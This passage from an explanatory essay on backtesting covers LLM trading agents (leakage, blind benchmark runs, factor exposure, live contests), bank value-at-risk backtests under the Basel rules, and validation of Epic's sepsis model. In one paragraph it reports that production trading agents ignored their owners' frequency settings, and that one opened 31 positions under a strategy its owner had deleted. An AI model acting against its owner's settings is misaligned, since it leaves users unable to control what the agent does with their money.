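The late headlines account for the whole profit. If each late headline led to one trade, those 178 trades earned 178 × 103.0 ≈ 18,300 basis points in the first version. All 444 trades earned 444 × 32.0 ≈ 14,200, so the other 266 lost about 4,100 basis points, or about 15 each.

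The two versions differ in when the news appears and in the price at which the backtest trades. Wang separated these by giving LLM agents the evening headlines early while still filling their orders at the next open. In the stocks with such headlines, the agents' decisions then earned 0.00% relative to the market over five days. Measured from the earlier close, the same decisions earned 0.53%, which was not statistically significant. So early news adds little to returns in a backtest that fills orders at a price a trader could really have got.

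Leaks of this kind are hard to see in the finished result, and checks for them can fail too. Wang's check takes a recorded run, replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones, and replays the model's recorded replies. The run passes only if everything the agent saw up to that day stays the same. To test the check, Wang planted 48 leaks, four kinds in each of 12 runs. The original version missed 12 of them. It examined three fixed days per run, but the agents traded only every fifth day, so in 2026 none of the days it examined could reveal a one-day leak. After Wang moved the check to the agents' decision days, it caught all 48.

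### Separating skill from exposure

Wang built these precautions into a benchmark called rta-bench-1. Agents start with $100,000 and trade 56 large US stocks in three periods: a rising market in 2026, the bear market of 2022, and the COVID-19 crash and rebound of 2020. They decide once every five trading days, see only headlines published before the close, and pay trading costs.

Each agent trades each period under two conditions. In a named run, it sees the real companies and dates. In a blind run, the software replaces names with codes and dates with day numbers, masks well-known people and products in the headlines, and rescales every price to start at 100. A difference between the two conditions shows how much the names affect the agent's trading, although blind runs may still contain clues.

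To find out where a return came from, Wang fitted this model to each run's daily returns:

r − r_f = α + β₁ × market + β₂ × size + β₃ × growth + β₄ × momentum + ε

Here r is the agent's return and r_f the return on short-term government debt. The four factors are the returns from holding the market and from favouring small companies over large ones, growth stocks over the rest, and recent winners over recent losers. The β values are the agent's exposures to these factors. α, or alpha, is the average return left over, which could reflect skill at picking stocks.

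Wang ran six models from four companies a total of 91 times. The largest were mid-size commercial models. The returns below are for blind runs.

| Period | S&P 500 fund | All 56 stocks, equally weighted | Simple trend-following rule | Average returns of the six models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | +12.1% | +11.4% | +19.0% | −0.6% to +8.1% |
| 2022 | −18.6% | −12.4% | −5.9% | −8.4% to +1.4% |
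| 2020 | +17.2% | +40.1% | +67.4% | +0.9% to +25.4% |

All six models beat the S&P 500 fund in 2022, when the market fell and the agents had on average only 44% of their money in stocks. A portfolio that is half in stocks loses about half as much as a falling market, so a backtest of that year alone would make a small stock holding look like trading skill. The 40.1% return on all 56 stocks in 2020 is also misleading, because Wang chose today's largest companies. Anyone who picked stocks from that list at random in 2020 would have bought firms that were about to do well.

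No run had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, exposure to the four factors made up 78% of the return, with gains and losses both counted as positive amounts. Earlier in 2026, in *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues tested agents on Chinese stocks with masked identities. Wang notes that they too traced most of the returns to market and style exposure.

The absence of significant alphas is weak evidence about any single agent. One run gives about a year of data, and its alpha has a standard error of 7.2% a year. An agent with a true alpha of 3%, which would make it an excellent investor, would need roughly 23 years of data to reach significance. The average alpha over all the runs is more informative. It is −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. This interval is probably too narrow, because Wang's calculation treats 18 combinations of model and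 period as independent observations, although there were only three markets.

Wang compared each of the agents' purchases and sales with the same trade in a random stock from the same sector on the same day. A run without skill should land at the 50th percentile on average, and the agents landed at the 54th. Removing the headlines from two models' prompts changed their returns by an average of −0.3 percentage points, with an interval from −3.4 to +2.7.

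Memory did not help here either. Across 43 pairs of runs, agents that saw the real names earned 1.3 points more, but they also had more exposure to the market and did not produce a greater number of significant alphas. GPT-5.6 Luna had recalled the moves of 2022 well, but its forecasts were no better when it saw the names. Leakage through memory seems to depend on the task, so a developer can't infer its size from a quiz on past events.

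Luck also affects comparisons between models. When two runs of the same model in the same period differed only in the seed, a number that controls random choices in the setup, they ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so a ranking based on one run per model would be mostly unreliable.

### Live contests and agents in production

A live test avoids leakage because the outcomes don't exist yet when the models trade. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models manage portfolios for 50 days, using current prices and news. One portfolio held US stocks and the other held bets on Polymarket, a site where people wager on future events. Models that ranked high on LMArena, where users vote on chatbots' answers, did not necessarily trade well.

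Over fifty trading days, a fifth of a year, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2.2. Even if general ability did help with trading, the effect would be hard to detect in a contest this short. Nobody can rerun the contest with other seeds, and a model released a year later can't trade those 50 days. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes a continuing live contest in stocks and cryptocurrencies, where the design of the agent affected results more than the choice of model. Its longer run will reduce the noise, but only as more trading days pass.

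A backtest on the months after a model's training cutoff is a compromise that anyone can repeat. Nguyen and Pham report that in one such test, using data from March to July 2025, most agents failed to beat buying and holding stocks. But each new model has a later cutoff, which leaves less data for a test of this kind. One model in Wang's study had a cutoff of June 2026, which left less than five months of the study's 2026 period.

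Deployment provides a larger record. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report on two groups of agents that their own company ran. In the first, 3,505 user-funded accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. The contest charged a 2.3% fee on every trade, and only 16.2% of the accounts finished with a profit. The second group consisted of 500 to 599 agents that users created between June and August. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price and never expire. Most used play money at live prices.

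Barton and colleagues found no sign that agents in either group could predict prices. In the second group, 41% of trades completed over four days in August made money, against 50% for human-scale retail accounts on the same exchange. Over a week, 15% of the agents and 53% of the retail accounts were in profit. The retail accounts came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful traders, and the periods were short. But the simulation left out funding charges and filled every order at the displayed price, so real losses would probably have been larger.

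The company also replayed 416 recorded situations with three leading models. The quality of the models' decisions was statistically indistinguishable, and Barton and colleagues add that the replay provides no evidence about live profit and loss. A small difference in timing could matter more than many of the improvements they were trying to measure. In one case, identical agents acted 15 minutes apart, and one lost $88 while the other gained $21.

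### Reported profit as evidence

In *The Alpha Illusion* (May 2026), Ye, Han and colleagues argue that reported alpha from LLM trading agents should not count as evidence for deployment. Their conclusion, quoted by the finance newsletter harbourfrontquant in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, is that public results cannot yet distinguish predictive ability from memory of the test period, omitted trading costs, noise in short samples, or undeclared exposures. Even a test without these problems would leave other gaps, since a model that sounds confident may not have a well-founded probability to trade on.

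They recommend that a paper make clear whether it offers a historical backtest, a prototype, a system ready for deployment or proof of autonomous trading ability, and that reviewers demand more evidence at each level.

Xu and colleagues examined 18 published studies of language models that trade and found none that fully documented when information became available, what the model could remember, how the stocks were chosen, what trading cost or how the developers selected the final configuration. FinMem's developers chose the risk setting that gave the highest return during the test. None of the evaluations corrected for the number of trials, for example with the deflated Sharpe ratio. Xu and colleagues chose the 18 studies by hand, so the count doesn't describe the whole field. In a broader survey of 80 trading systems, Xia and colleagues found that 50 reported splitting their data chronologically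 and 47 reported trading costs. A study can report these and still fail Xu and colleagues' stricter criteria.

The argument applies more strongly to good results than to bad ones. Memory and early news usually make an agent look better, so an agent that finds no edge even in a period it remembers probably won't find one in a new period. This makes Wang's results for 2020 and 2022 more convincing, at least for agents that rely on public prices and headlines. An agent with private data or a much faster news feed could do better.

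### Testing conduct instead of profit

Wang's agents were much better at following instructions than at picking stocks. In one experiment, the prompt required GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of the portfolio in cash whenever the benchmark's indicators classified the market as uncertain or hostile to risk. Wang compared six runs with this rule to six without it, using a smaller list of nine stocks and index funds.

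| Effect of the cash rule | Average change, in percentage points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the portfolio in stocks | −30.3 | −36.2 to −24.6 |
| Largest fall from a peak | −9.4 | −14.5 to −5.7 |
| Total return | −5.6 | −19.4 to +4.5 |

The same six pairs provided clear evidence about conduct but almost none about profit. The share of an agent's portfolio held in stocks depends mainly on its own orders, which a tester can observe at every decision. Its return also depends on what the market does next, and a year of data contains only one market history. Backtests are therefore more promising for studying conduct than profit, especially for safety, where the developer may care more about whether the agent respects a limit than about how much it earns.

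An average does not prove compliance, because the agent could hold plenty of cash on most days and still break the rule on a few, perhaps the dangerous ones. A direct test would count violations. The six runs contained fewer than 300 decisions, so even with no violations, the failure rate could be as high as about 1% by the rule of three. Compliance also doesn't show that the rule is a good one. In the same study, a fixed requirement to hold 30% cash improved the return by 11.9 points in 2022 and reduced it by 21.4 in 2020.

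An agent's behavior can also change with the software around the model. In both of Barton and colleagues' systems, users could set sliders for risk and trading frequency and write instructions in plain language. When the two conflicted, agents in the first system generally followed the sliders, but agents in the second routinely followed the text over the frequency slider. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted. A test of the first system would not have shown how the second handled the same kind of conflict.

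No model in Wang's experiments borrowed money to trade, even when its account allowed it. In Barton and colleagues' second system, the median position was five times as large as the deposit behind it. The models and markets were different. Users' risk settings also strongly affected how much their agents borrowed, so a test with default settings would have been a poor guide to what those agents did.

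When a position funded with borrowed money loses too much, the exchange liquidates it, or closes it by force. This happened to 205 of 6,400 positions (3.2%), and those positions accounted for 74% of gross losses. Most of them, 128, belonged to agents that followed recent price trends and had the frequency slider at its maximum. Agents with these settings held about 11% of all positions, and roughly 18% of their positions were liquidated. None of the 411 positions held by trend-following agents with a lower frequency setting were liquidated.

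## Bank risk models before and after 2008

Supervisors require large banks to hold capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses, against the bonds, shares, currencies and derivatives they trade. Since the late 1990s supervisors have let many banks calculate this requirement with their own risk models if the models pass a backtest. Every quarter the bank counts the days on which its losses exceeded the model's forecast. If there are too many, its capital requirement rises, and in serious cases it may lose permission to use the model.

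This kind of backtest compares forecasts that the model made in daily use with what happened next. This removes most of the leakage and selection that inflate results when a trading strategy is rerun on old prices. Small samples and changes in market regime are still problems.

### Value at risk

The forecast is called value at risk (VaR), the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only 1% of days. If L is the loss over the next day, the 99% VaR is the number v for which

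P(L > v) = 0.01

A bank with a VaR of €20 million expects to lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year, but VaR doesn't measure how much more.

Many banks estimate VaR by historical simulation:

1. Take the positions that the bank holds tonight.
2. Apply the price changes of each of the last 250 trading days to them, which gives 250 possible results for tomorrow.
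3. Sort the results and use the third-worst loss as the VaR (conventions differ slightly).

The estimate depends on which days are in the window. Suppose a bank holds €1 billion of shares, and the daily changes in their value had a standard deviation of 0.6% over a calm year. If the changes follow a bell curve, the VaR is about 2.33 × 0.6% × €1 billion, or €14 million. If volatility then doubles, losses will exceed €14 million on 12% of days, and if it quadruples, on 28%.

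The VaR rises only as bad days enter the window, after the bank has already taken the losses. In an extreme case, every new loss is larger than any in the old window. The first three losses then all exceed the VaR. Each later loss exceeds it only if it is among the three largest so far, which has a probability of 3/m for the m-th loss. If the bank loses money on half of all days, it can expect about eight exceedances in the first two months and 14 in the first year.

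Other methods have the same weakness. Deutsche Bank (2019) draws random scenarios from a fitted distribution, but it estimates volatilities and correlations from the last 261 trading days, weighted equally. The bank warns that this backward-looking method can understate risk, as it did in 2008, or overstate it.

### The traffic-light test

The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from major economies, set out the test in its *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (January 1996). The test compares each day's VaR with the next day's result over the most recent 250 trading days. It sorts banks into three zones by counting the days, called exceptions, when the loss exceeded VaR. A bank's capital requirement was normally its average ten-day VaR over the last 60 days, times a multiplier that depended on its zone.

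| Zone | Exceedances in 250 days | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 |

The increases in the multiplier are meant to bring a faulty model back to the 99% standard. Five exceedances in 250 days imply that the VaR covers only 98% of days. On a bell curve, the 99% point is about 1.14 times as far from the mean as the 98% point, so the multiplier rises from 3 to about 3.4. A bank in the yellow zone can avoid the increase by showing that its model is sound, but in the red zone the increase is almost automatic.

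The count also depends on how the bank measures the day's result. It can calculate what its evening positions would have earned if it had made no trades the next day, or use the actual result, which includes the day's trading and may include fees. Steady fee income can hide a faulty model. In 2018 Deutsche Bank had one exceedance on the first measure and none on the second.

### What 250 days can reveal

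If each day has the same probability p of an exceedance, independently of the others, the number of exceedances follows the binomial distribution:

P(k exceedances) = C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For a correct model p is 0.01, and adding up the probabilities for k = 0 to 4 gives 89.2%. The remaining 10.8% is the chance that a correct model leaves the green zone through bad luck. The Committee's own tables give these probabilities for worse models:

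| True share of days with an exceedance | Expected exceedances | Green | Yellow | Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (correct model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model whose VaR is exceeded twice as often as it should be still has a 44% chance of a green result. A stricter threshold would catch more of these models but would also flag more correct ones. Even with the existing threshold, a correct model has a 68% chance of at least one yellow or red result in ten separate years. The Basel Committee acknowledged that no single threshold keeps both kinds of error low, so it chose three zones.

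More data would help, but by a rough calculation, a supervisor would need 1,600 trading days to distinguish a true rate of 1% from one of 2% with both error rates at about 5%. That is more than six years, and by then the bank would probably have changed its positions and its model.

### Why clusters matter more than the count

The binomial calculation assumes that days are independent. In real markets, turbulent days tend to cluster, and a VaR estimated from a long window is too low for all of those days.

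Two banks with four exceedances each in a year are both rated green, even if one bank's are months apart and the other's all fall in a single week. If exceedances were independent, the chance that four would fall within five consecutive trading days would be about 1 in 160,000, so the second bank's model is almost certainly too slow to react. Counting exceedances can't detect this, but a simple additional test can, by checking whether an exceedance is more likely on the day after another one.

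The second bank is also in more danger. Banks could convert a one-day VaR to ten days by multiplying it by √10, so the capital requirement in the green zone was about 9.5 times the daily VaR (3 × √10). Four losses of 2.5 times the daily VaR add up to 10 times the daily VaR. If they come in one week, they use up all the capital required for market risk before the bank can raise more or sell its positions. The same losses are much easier to survive when they are spread over a year.

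The 1996 framework treats clusters more leniently. It notes that a major regime shift can produce many exceedances for a single reason, and that in extraordinary circumstances supervisors might then just require the bank to update its model quickly. This is a reasonable way to judge the model's design, since ten exceedances with one cause are weaker evidence of bad design than ten with separate causes. But it is the wrong way to judge the bank's safety, because clustered exceedances are more dangerous to a bank than scattered ones.

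### The exceedances of 2007 and 2008

US mortgage securities began to lose value rapidly in the summer of 2007. FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter* reports that the Swiss bank UBS had 16 exceedances that quarter, or about one every four trading days. Credit Suisse had seven, after two in the first half of the year. Bear Stearns, a New York investment bank, had ten, but it used a 95% VaR, which would normally produce about three per quarter.

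The 16 exceedances were the first at UBS since 1998. The bank had gone more than eight years, or some 2,100 trading days, without one. By the rule of three, that puts the upper bound on the exceedance rate at about 0.14%. A correct 99% model would have produced about 21 exceedances in that time, and the chance of none is less than one in a billion. So the VaR was too high in the calm years, an error the traffic-light test counts as green. The long record was good evidence only about those years, and a few weeks later the VaR was far too low.

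Deutsche Bank had 12 exceedances in 2007 and 35 in 2008, compared with an expected two or three a year. Its average VaR rose by 42% in 2008, to €122 million, so the model was responding, but not fast enough. The penalty scale also did not go high enough. The bell-curve calculation behind the multipliers gives about 6.5 for 35 exceedances in 250 days, but the scale ends at 4.

In 2009 the bank had one exceedance, and it credited a better model and calmer markets. The model's data window probably helped too, because it still included the autumn of 2008 for much of the year, which kept the VaR high. The same slow response can therefore produce a red backtest result during a crisis and a green one afterwards.

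A count of exceedances does not measure their size, and UBS reported a net loss of 20.9 billion Swiss francs for 2008. *UBS report lists failures in risk management* describes the bank's own inquiry, which called the investment bank's dependence on VaR "inappropriate" and found that the bank lacked the systems to handle the complex products it traded. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) concluded that UBS did not recognise major risks until the crisis was under way. A backtest is little help with this kind of error, because when a model assigns almost no risk to a position, the mistake does not show up in the results until the position loses money.

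### The case for the test

The test's defenders can point out that it was designed to find gross errors and that it found them. Within one quarter, UBS went from a clean record to more exceedances than the red zone requires, a year before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The 1996 framework says that no VaR model is immune to a change in market behaviour. The multiplier of three also left a large margin for error.

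VaR was not designed to describe the worst 1% of days. Deutsche Bank wrote in its report for 2008 that VaR was suited to normal market conditions and "not adequate to measure the tail risks". The bank used stress tests for those risks, estimating losses in severe scenarios.

The bank's scenarios also failed. The bank updated them during 2008 to match the events of 2007 and early 2008, but several still underestimated the market moves later that year. They also overestimated how easily the bank could sell or hedge positions when trading in convertible bonds, loans and credit derivatives had largely stopped.

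The defence is sound for the backtest as a check on a forecasting model. It is weaker for the rules as a whole, because they set the capital needed for bad days at three times a forecast about ordinary days. A green backtest result could show, at best, that the forecast was about right.

### March 2020

The COVID-19 crash caused many new exceedances after a calm 2019. On 16 March 2020 the S&P 500 index of US shares fell by 12%. Under the ordinary rules, many banks faced higher multipliers just as their VaRs were rising.

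Supervisors softened the consequences. At the end of March the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the higher multipliers by reducing another capital charge. In April the European Central Bank temporarily lowered the part of the multiplier that it sets. In June a change to EU law allowed supervisors to disregard exceedances from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from flaws in the model.

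There were good reasons for this relief. Higher requirements in a crash push banks to sell, which can drive prices down further, and an exceedance on a day when shares fall by 12% is weak evidence about a model's quality. But the relief also weakens the incentive to build models that react quickly, because banks that had chosen a slow window received it along with banks that were merely unlucky.

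### Stressed windows and expected shortfall

In 2009 the Basel Committee added a second figure, stressed VaR, to the capital requirement. It applies the price changes from a year of severe market stress, such as 2008, to the bank's current positions. In the earlier example, the shares have a VaR of €14 million at a volatility of 0.6% a day. If volatility in the stressed year was 2.4% a day, the stressed VaR is €56 million. The bank must add the two, so the base for its requirement rises from €14 million to €70 million, and most of that no longer falls after a calm year.

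Stressed VaR addresses the problem of estimating risk from a calm period, but only for crises that have already happened. Deutsche Bank's scenarios of 2008 show how quickly a new crisis can exceed the last one. Stressed VaR is also hard to check. The traffic-light test continued to use ordinary VaR, and losses should almost never exceed stressed VaR in a normal year, so a year without such losses would be weak evidence that the figure is accurate.

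The next reform replaced VaR in the capital calculation with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. If losses follow a bell curve, expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 99% VaR of 2.33. The two measures differ more when extreme losses are larger than a bell curve implies. Two portfolios can both have a VaR of €14 million even if one loses €16 million on its worst days and the other loses €200 million. Their expected shortfalls will differ, provided the data include those days. A year of trading has only about six days in the worst 2.5%, so one missing disaster can change the average greatly.

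The Basel Committee's Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), published in 2016 and revised in 2019, sets market-risk rules that use expected shortfall and stressed data and allow for the time it takes to sell different assets. Backtests still count VaR exceedances, and the committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* extends backtesting to individual trading desks. A desk loses the right to use its model if it has more than 12 exceedances of the 99% VaR in a year, or more than 30 of the 97.5% VaR. By the 1996 tables, a desk with exceedances of the 99% VaR on 5% of days, five times the correct rate, would still stay within the limit of 12 about 52% of the time.

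### The rules in 2026

Ten years after the Committee first published the FRTB, the largest jurisdictions are still adjusting it.

- In the EU, the rules are due to apply from 1 January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* adds three years of relief, including a multiplier that offsets increases in capital, unless Parliament or the Council objects. Permanent changes are still in preparation, according to Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*.
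- The UK will apply the requirements for internal models a year later than the rest of its new capital rules, on 1 January 2028. Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA consults on adjustments to its market risk internal model approach* (2026) attributes the delay to uncertainty about when other countries will act.
- In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would replace VaR with expected shortfall. On 1 December the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, said that it expected to finalise the rules shortly but gave no date, as EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports.

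Banks can also avoid the backtest by replacing their models with a standard formula that uses risk weights set by regulators. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that the EU's temporary relief has done little to encourage the use of internal models. Risk managers interviewed for *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) expect further reforms to increase that use only slightly, and only on some trading desks.

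## A hospital model for predicting sepsis

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection, in which the body damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software many US hospitals use for patient records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Banks must count their risk models' failures every year, but Epic's model was in use at hundreds of hospitals before anyone outside the company had published a thorough test of it. Researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation in June 2021, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

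The model is a logistic regression. It adds up weighted items from the patient's record and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 100. One of the items is whether the patient is receiving antibiotics. Epic fitted the weights to data from three health care organisations it has not named. The software updates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan's hospital chose 6.

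### Thresholds and the AUC

Suppose three of eight hospital patients develop sepsis. Their highest scores are 9, 7 and 2, and the other five patients' highest scores are 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1. A threshold of 6 produces four alerts, for the patients with scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6.

- Sensitivity is the share of sepsis patients who trigger an alert, here two out of three, or 67%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are for sepsis patients, here two out of four, or 50%.

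Raising the threshold to 9 increases PPV to 100% but cuts sensitivity to 33%. Lowering it to 2 catches all three sepsis patients, but four of the seven alerts are false.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank patients, whatever the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The example has 3 × 5 = 15 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in 10 of them, so the AUC is 0.67. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

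The PPV also depends on how common sepsis is. If s is the sensitivity, f the share of other patients who trigger an alert, and π the share of all patients who develop sepsis, then

PPV = s × π / (s × π + f × (1 − π))

In the example, f is 2/5 and π is 3/8. If only 7% of patients developed sepsis, the same sensitivity and f would give a PPV of 11% instead of 50%.

### The test at Michigan

An external validation tests a model on data from a site that wasn't used to build it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

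The published totals at the threshold of 6 imply these counts:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. It triggered alerts in 18% of stays, so random alerts at the same rate would have caught about 18% of the cases.

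Doctors had often recognised sepsis without the model's help. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed still received antibiotics in time, meaning before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. Of the 843 patients it caught, 183 did not receive them in time. These figures imply that the model flagged about 39% of the sepsis patients who were treated in time, but only about 21% of those who were not, for whom an early warning is most useful.

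The interval around 0.63 is narrow because of the large number of stays, but all of them were at one hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies with 922,754 encounters and found a pooled AUC of 0.65. The heterogeneity index was 99.7%, which means that almost all of the variation between results came from real differences between hospitals or methods, not chance. A hospital therefore can't assume that the pooled figure applies to its own patients.

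### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also called Michigan's threshold relatively low, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net". A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model, which already caught only a third of the cases, would then catch even fewer. The threshold also can't explain the gap in AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that hospitals couldn't refit the first version to their own patients because its coefficients were fixed.

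In a statement quoted by TechTarget, Epic argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That would be a real benefit, but it would take 38 alerts to find each such patient. If a nurse needs five minutes to check an alert, that is about three hours of work, which may be worthwhile to treat one sepsis patient earlier. But this assumes that nurses still check carefully after dozens of false alarms. Hospital staff use the term "alert fatigue" for the tendency to stop doing so.

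Epic and the study also defined sepsis differently. The study's senior author, Karandeep Singh, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone. His team used clinical criteria such as signs of organ dysfunction, which also give a time of onset. Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may come from the definition rather than the patients.

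### Alerts after doctors had acted

Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis, but doctors often act before a patient meets the criteria for sepsis. They may order antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a measurement of lactate, which can rise when organs are short of oxygen. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

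The researchers tested the same model on the same patients in three ways, each time using the model's highest score in the period they were counting.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

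About 5% of all the patients had sepsis, so alerts with a PPV of 5% were no better than random ones.

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The order enters the patient's record, and at 10:20 the model's score rises above 6. At 11:00 the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. A test that measures from the time the patient meets the criteria counts this as a 40-minute advance warning, even though the doctor had acted 20 minutes before the score rose.

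This is a form of leakage, even though the antibiotic order is in the record at 10:20 and the model could read it in real use too. The hospital wants to know whether the model can warn a doctor who has not yet noticed anything, when there is no order to read. The model's test score partly reflects the doctor's judgement. Testing on held-out patients or at a new hospital doesn't remove this leak, because doctors everywhere order tests and drugs when they suspect sepsis.

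Leakage explains at most part of the fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47, because there is also less information of any kind early in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model. By a rough calculation, more than half of the fall for Epic's model would therefore have happened without clues from doctors' orders.

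The first order is also an imperfect sign that doctors suspected sepsis. In 47% of the sepsis cases it was for a lactate test, which a doctor may order without being convinced that the patient has sepsis. If only orders for antibiotics and fluids count as signs that doctors had recognised sepsis, the AUC is 0.55, which is more favourable to the model but still close to chance.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reported similar results from two county emergency departments. The median warning time was zero minutes, and half of the alerts for sepsis patients came after onset.

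### Spring 2020

COVID-19 brought a distribution shift within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case, counting at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
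| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this explains only part of the change. Even if the missing patients were included and none had triggered an alert, the rate would still have been 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients) instead of 21%.

Nurses at the University of Michigan reported getting too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The study did not measure accuracy, so some of the additional alerts may have been for patients in danger. But hospitals had built their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct warning about a patient with a severe viral infection might have prompted the wrong response.

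Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as patients without it, despite the large difference in alerts. The AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients. If everyone's score rises by the same amount, the AUC stays the same while many more patients cross the alert threshold. It would therefore have given little warning of the problem, which the nurses noticed because they had to answer the alerts.

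### A version fitted to each hospital

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the single weighted sum with many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and hospitals can fit it to their own past patients. It also switches to a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, which requires both a suspected infection, shown by a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, and a marked worsening in organ function.

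Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version at four US health systems. A prospective validation uses scores that the model produces in live use, not scores reconstructed from old records. All four health systems had fitted the model to their own data beforehand. The study covered 227,091 visits and stays, 7,401 of them with sepsis. To compare the health systems, the researchers set a threshold for each one so that the model caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

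| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC before the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before doctors' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before doctors' first order, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

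This time the developer's figures were a good guide to performance elsewhere. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites, and the outside results were similar or better. Counting only scores from before doctors' first order lowered the AUC by just 0.01 to 0.03, so the new version depends far less than the old one on clues from doctors. Local fitting and the new definition probably both helped, but their effects can't be separated because no site ran the new version without local fitting.

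The rise in AUC from 0.63 in 2021 to 0.82 or more reflects a different mix of patients as well as improvements to the model. The new study includes many short emergency visits, and it is easier to rank a sepsis patient above someone who goes home after five hours. On these patients the old version had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new version did better at all four sites.

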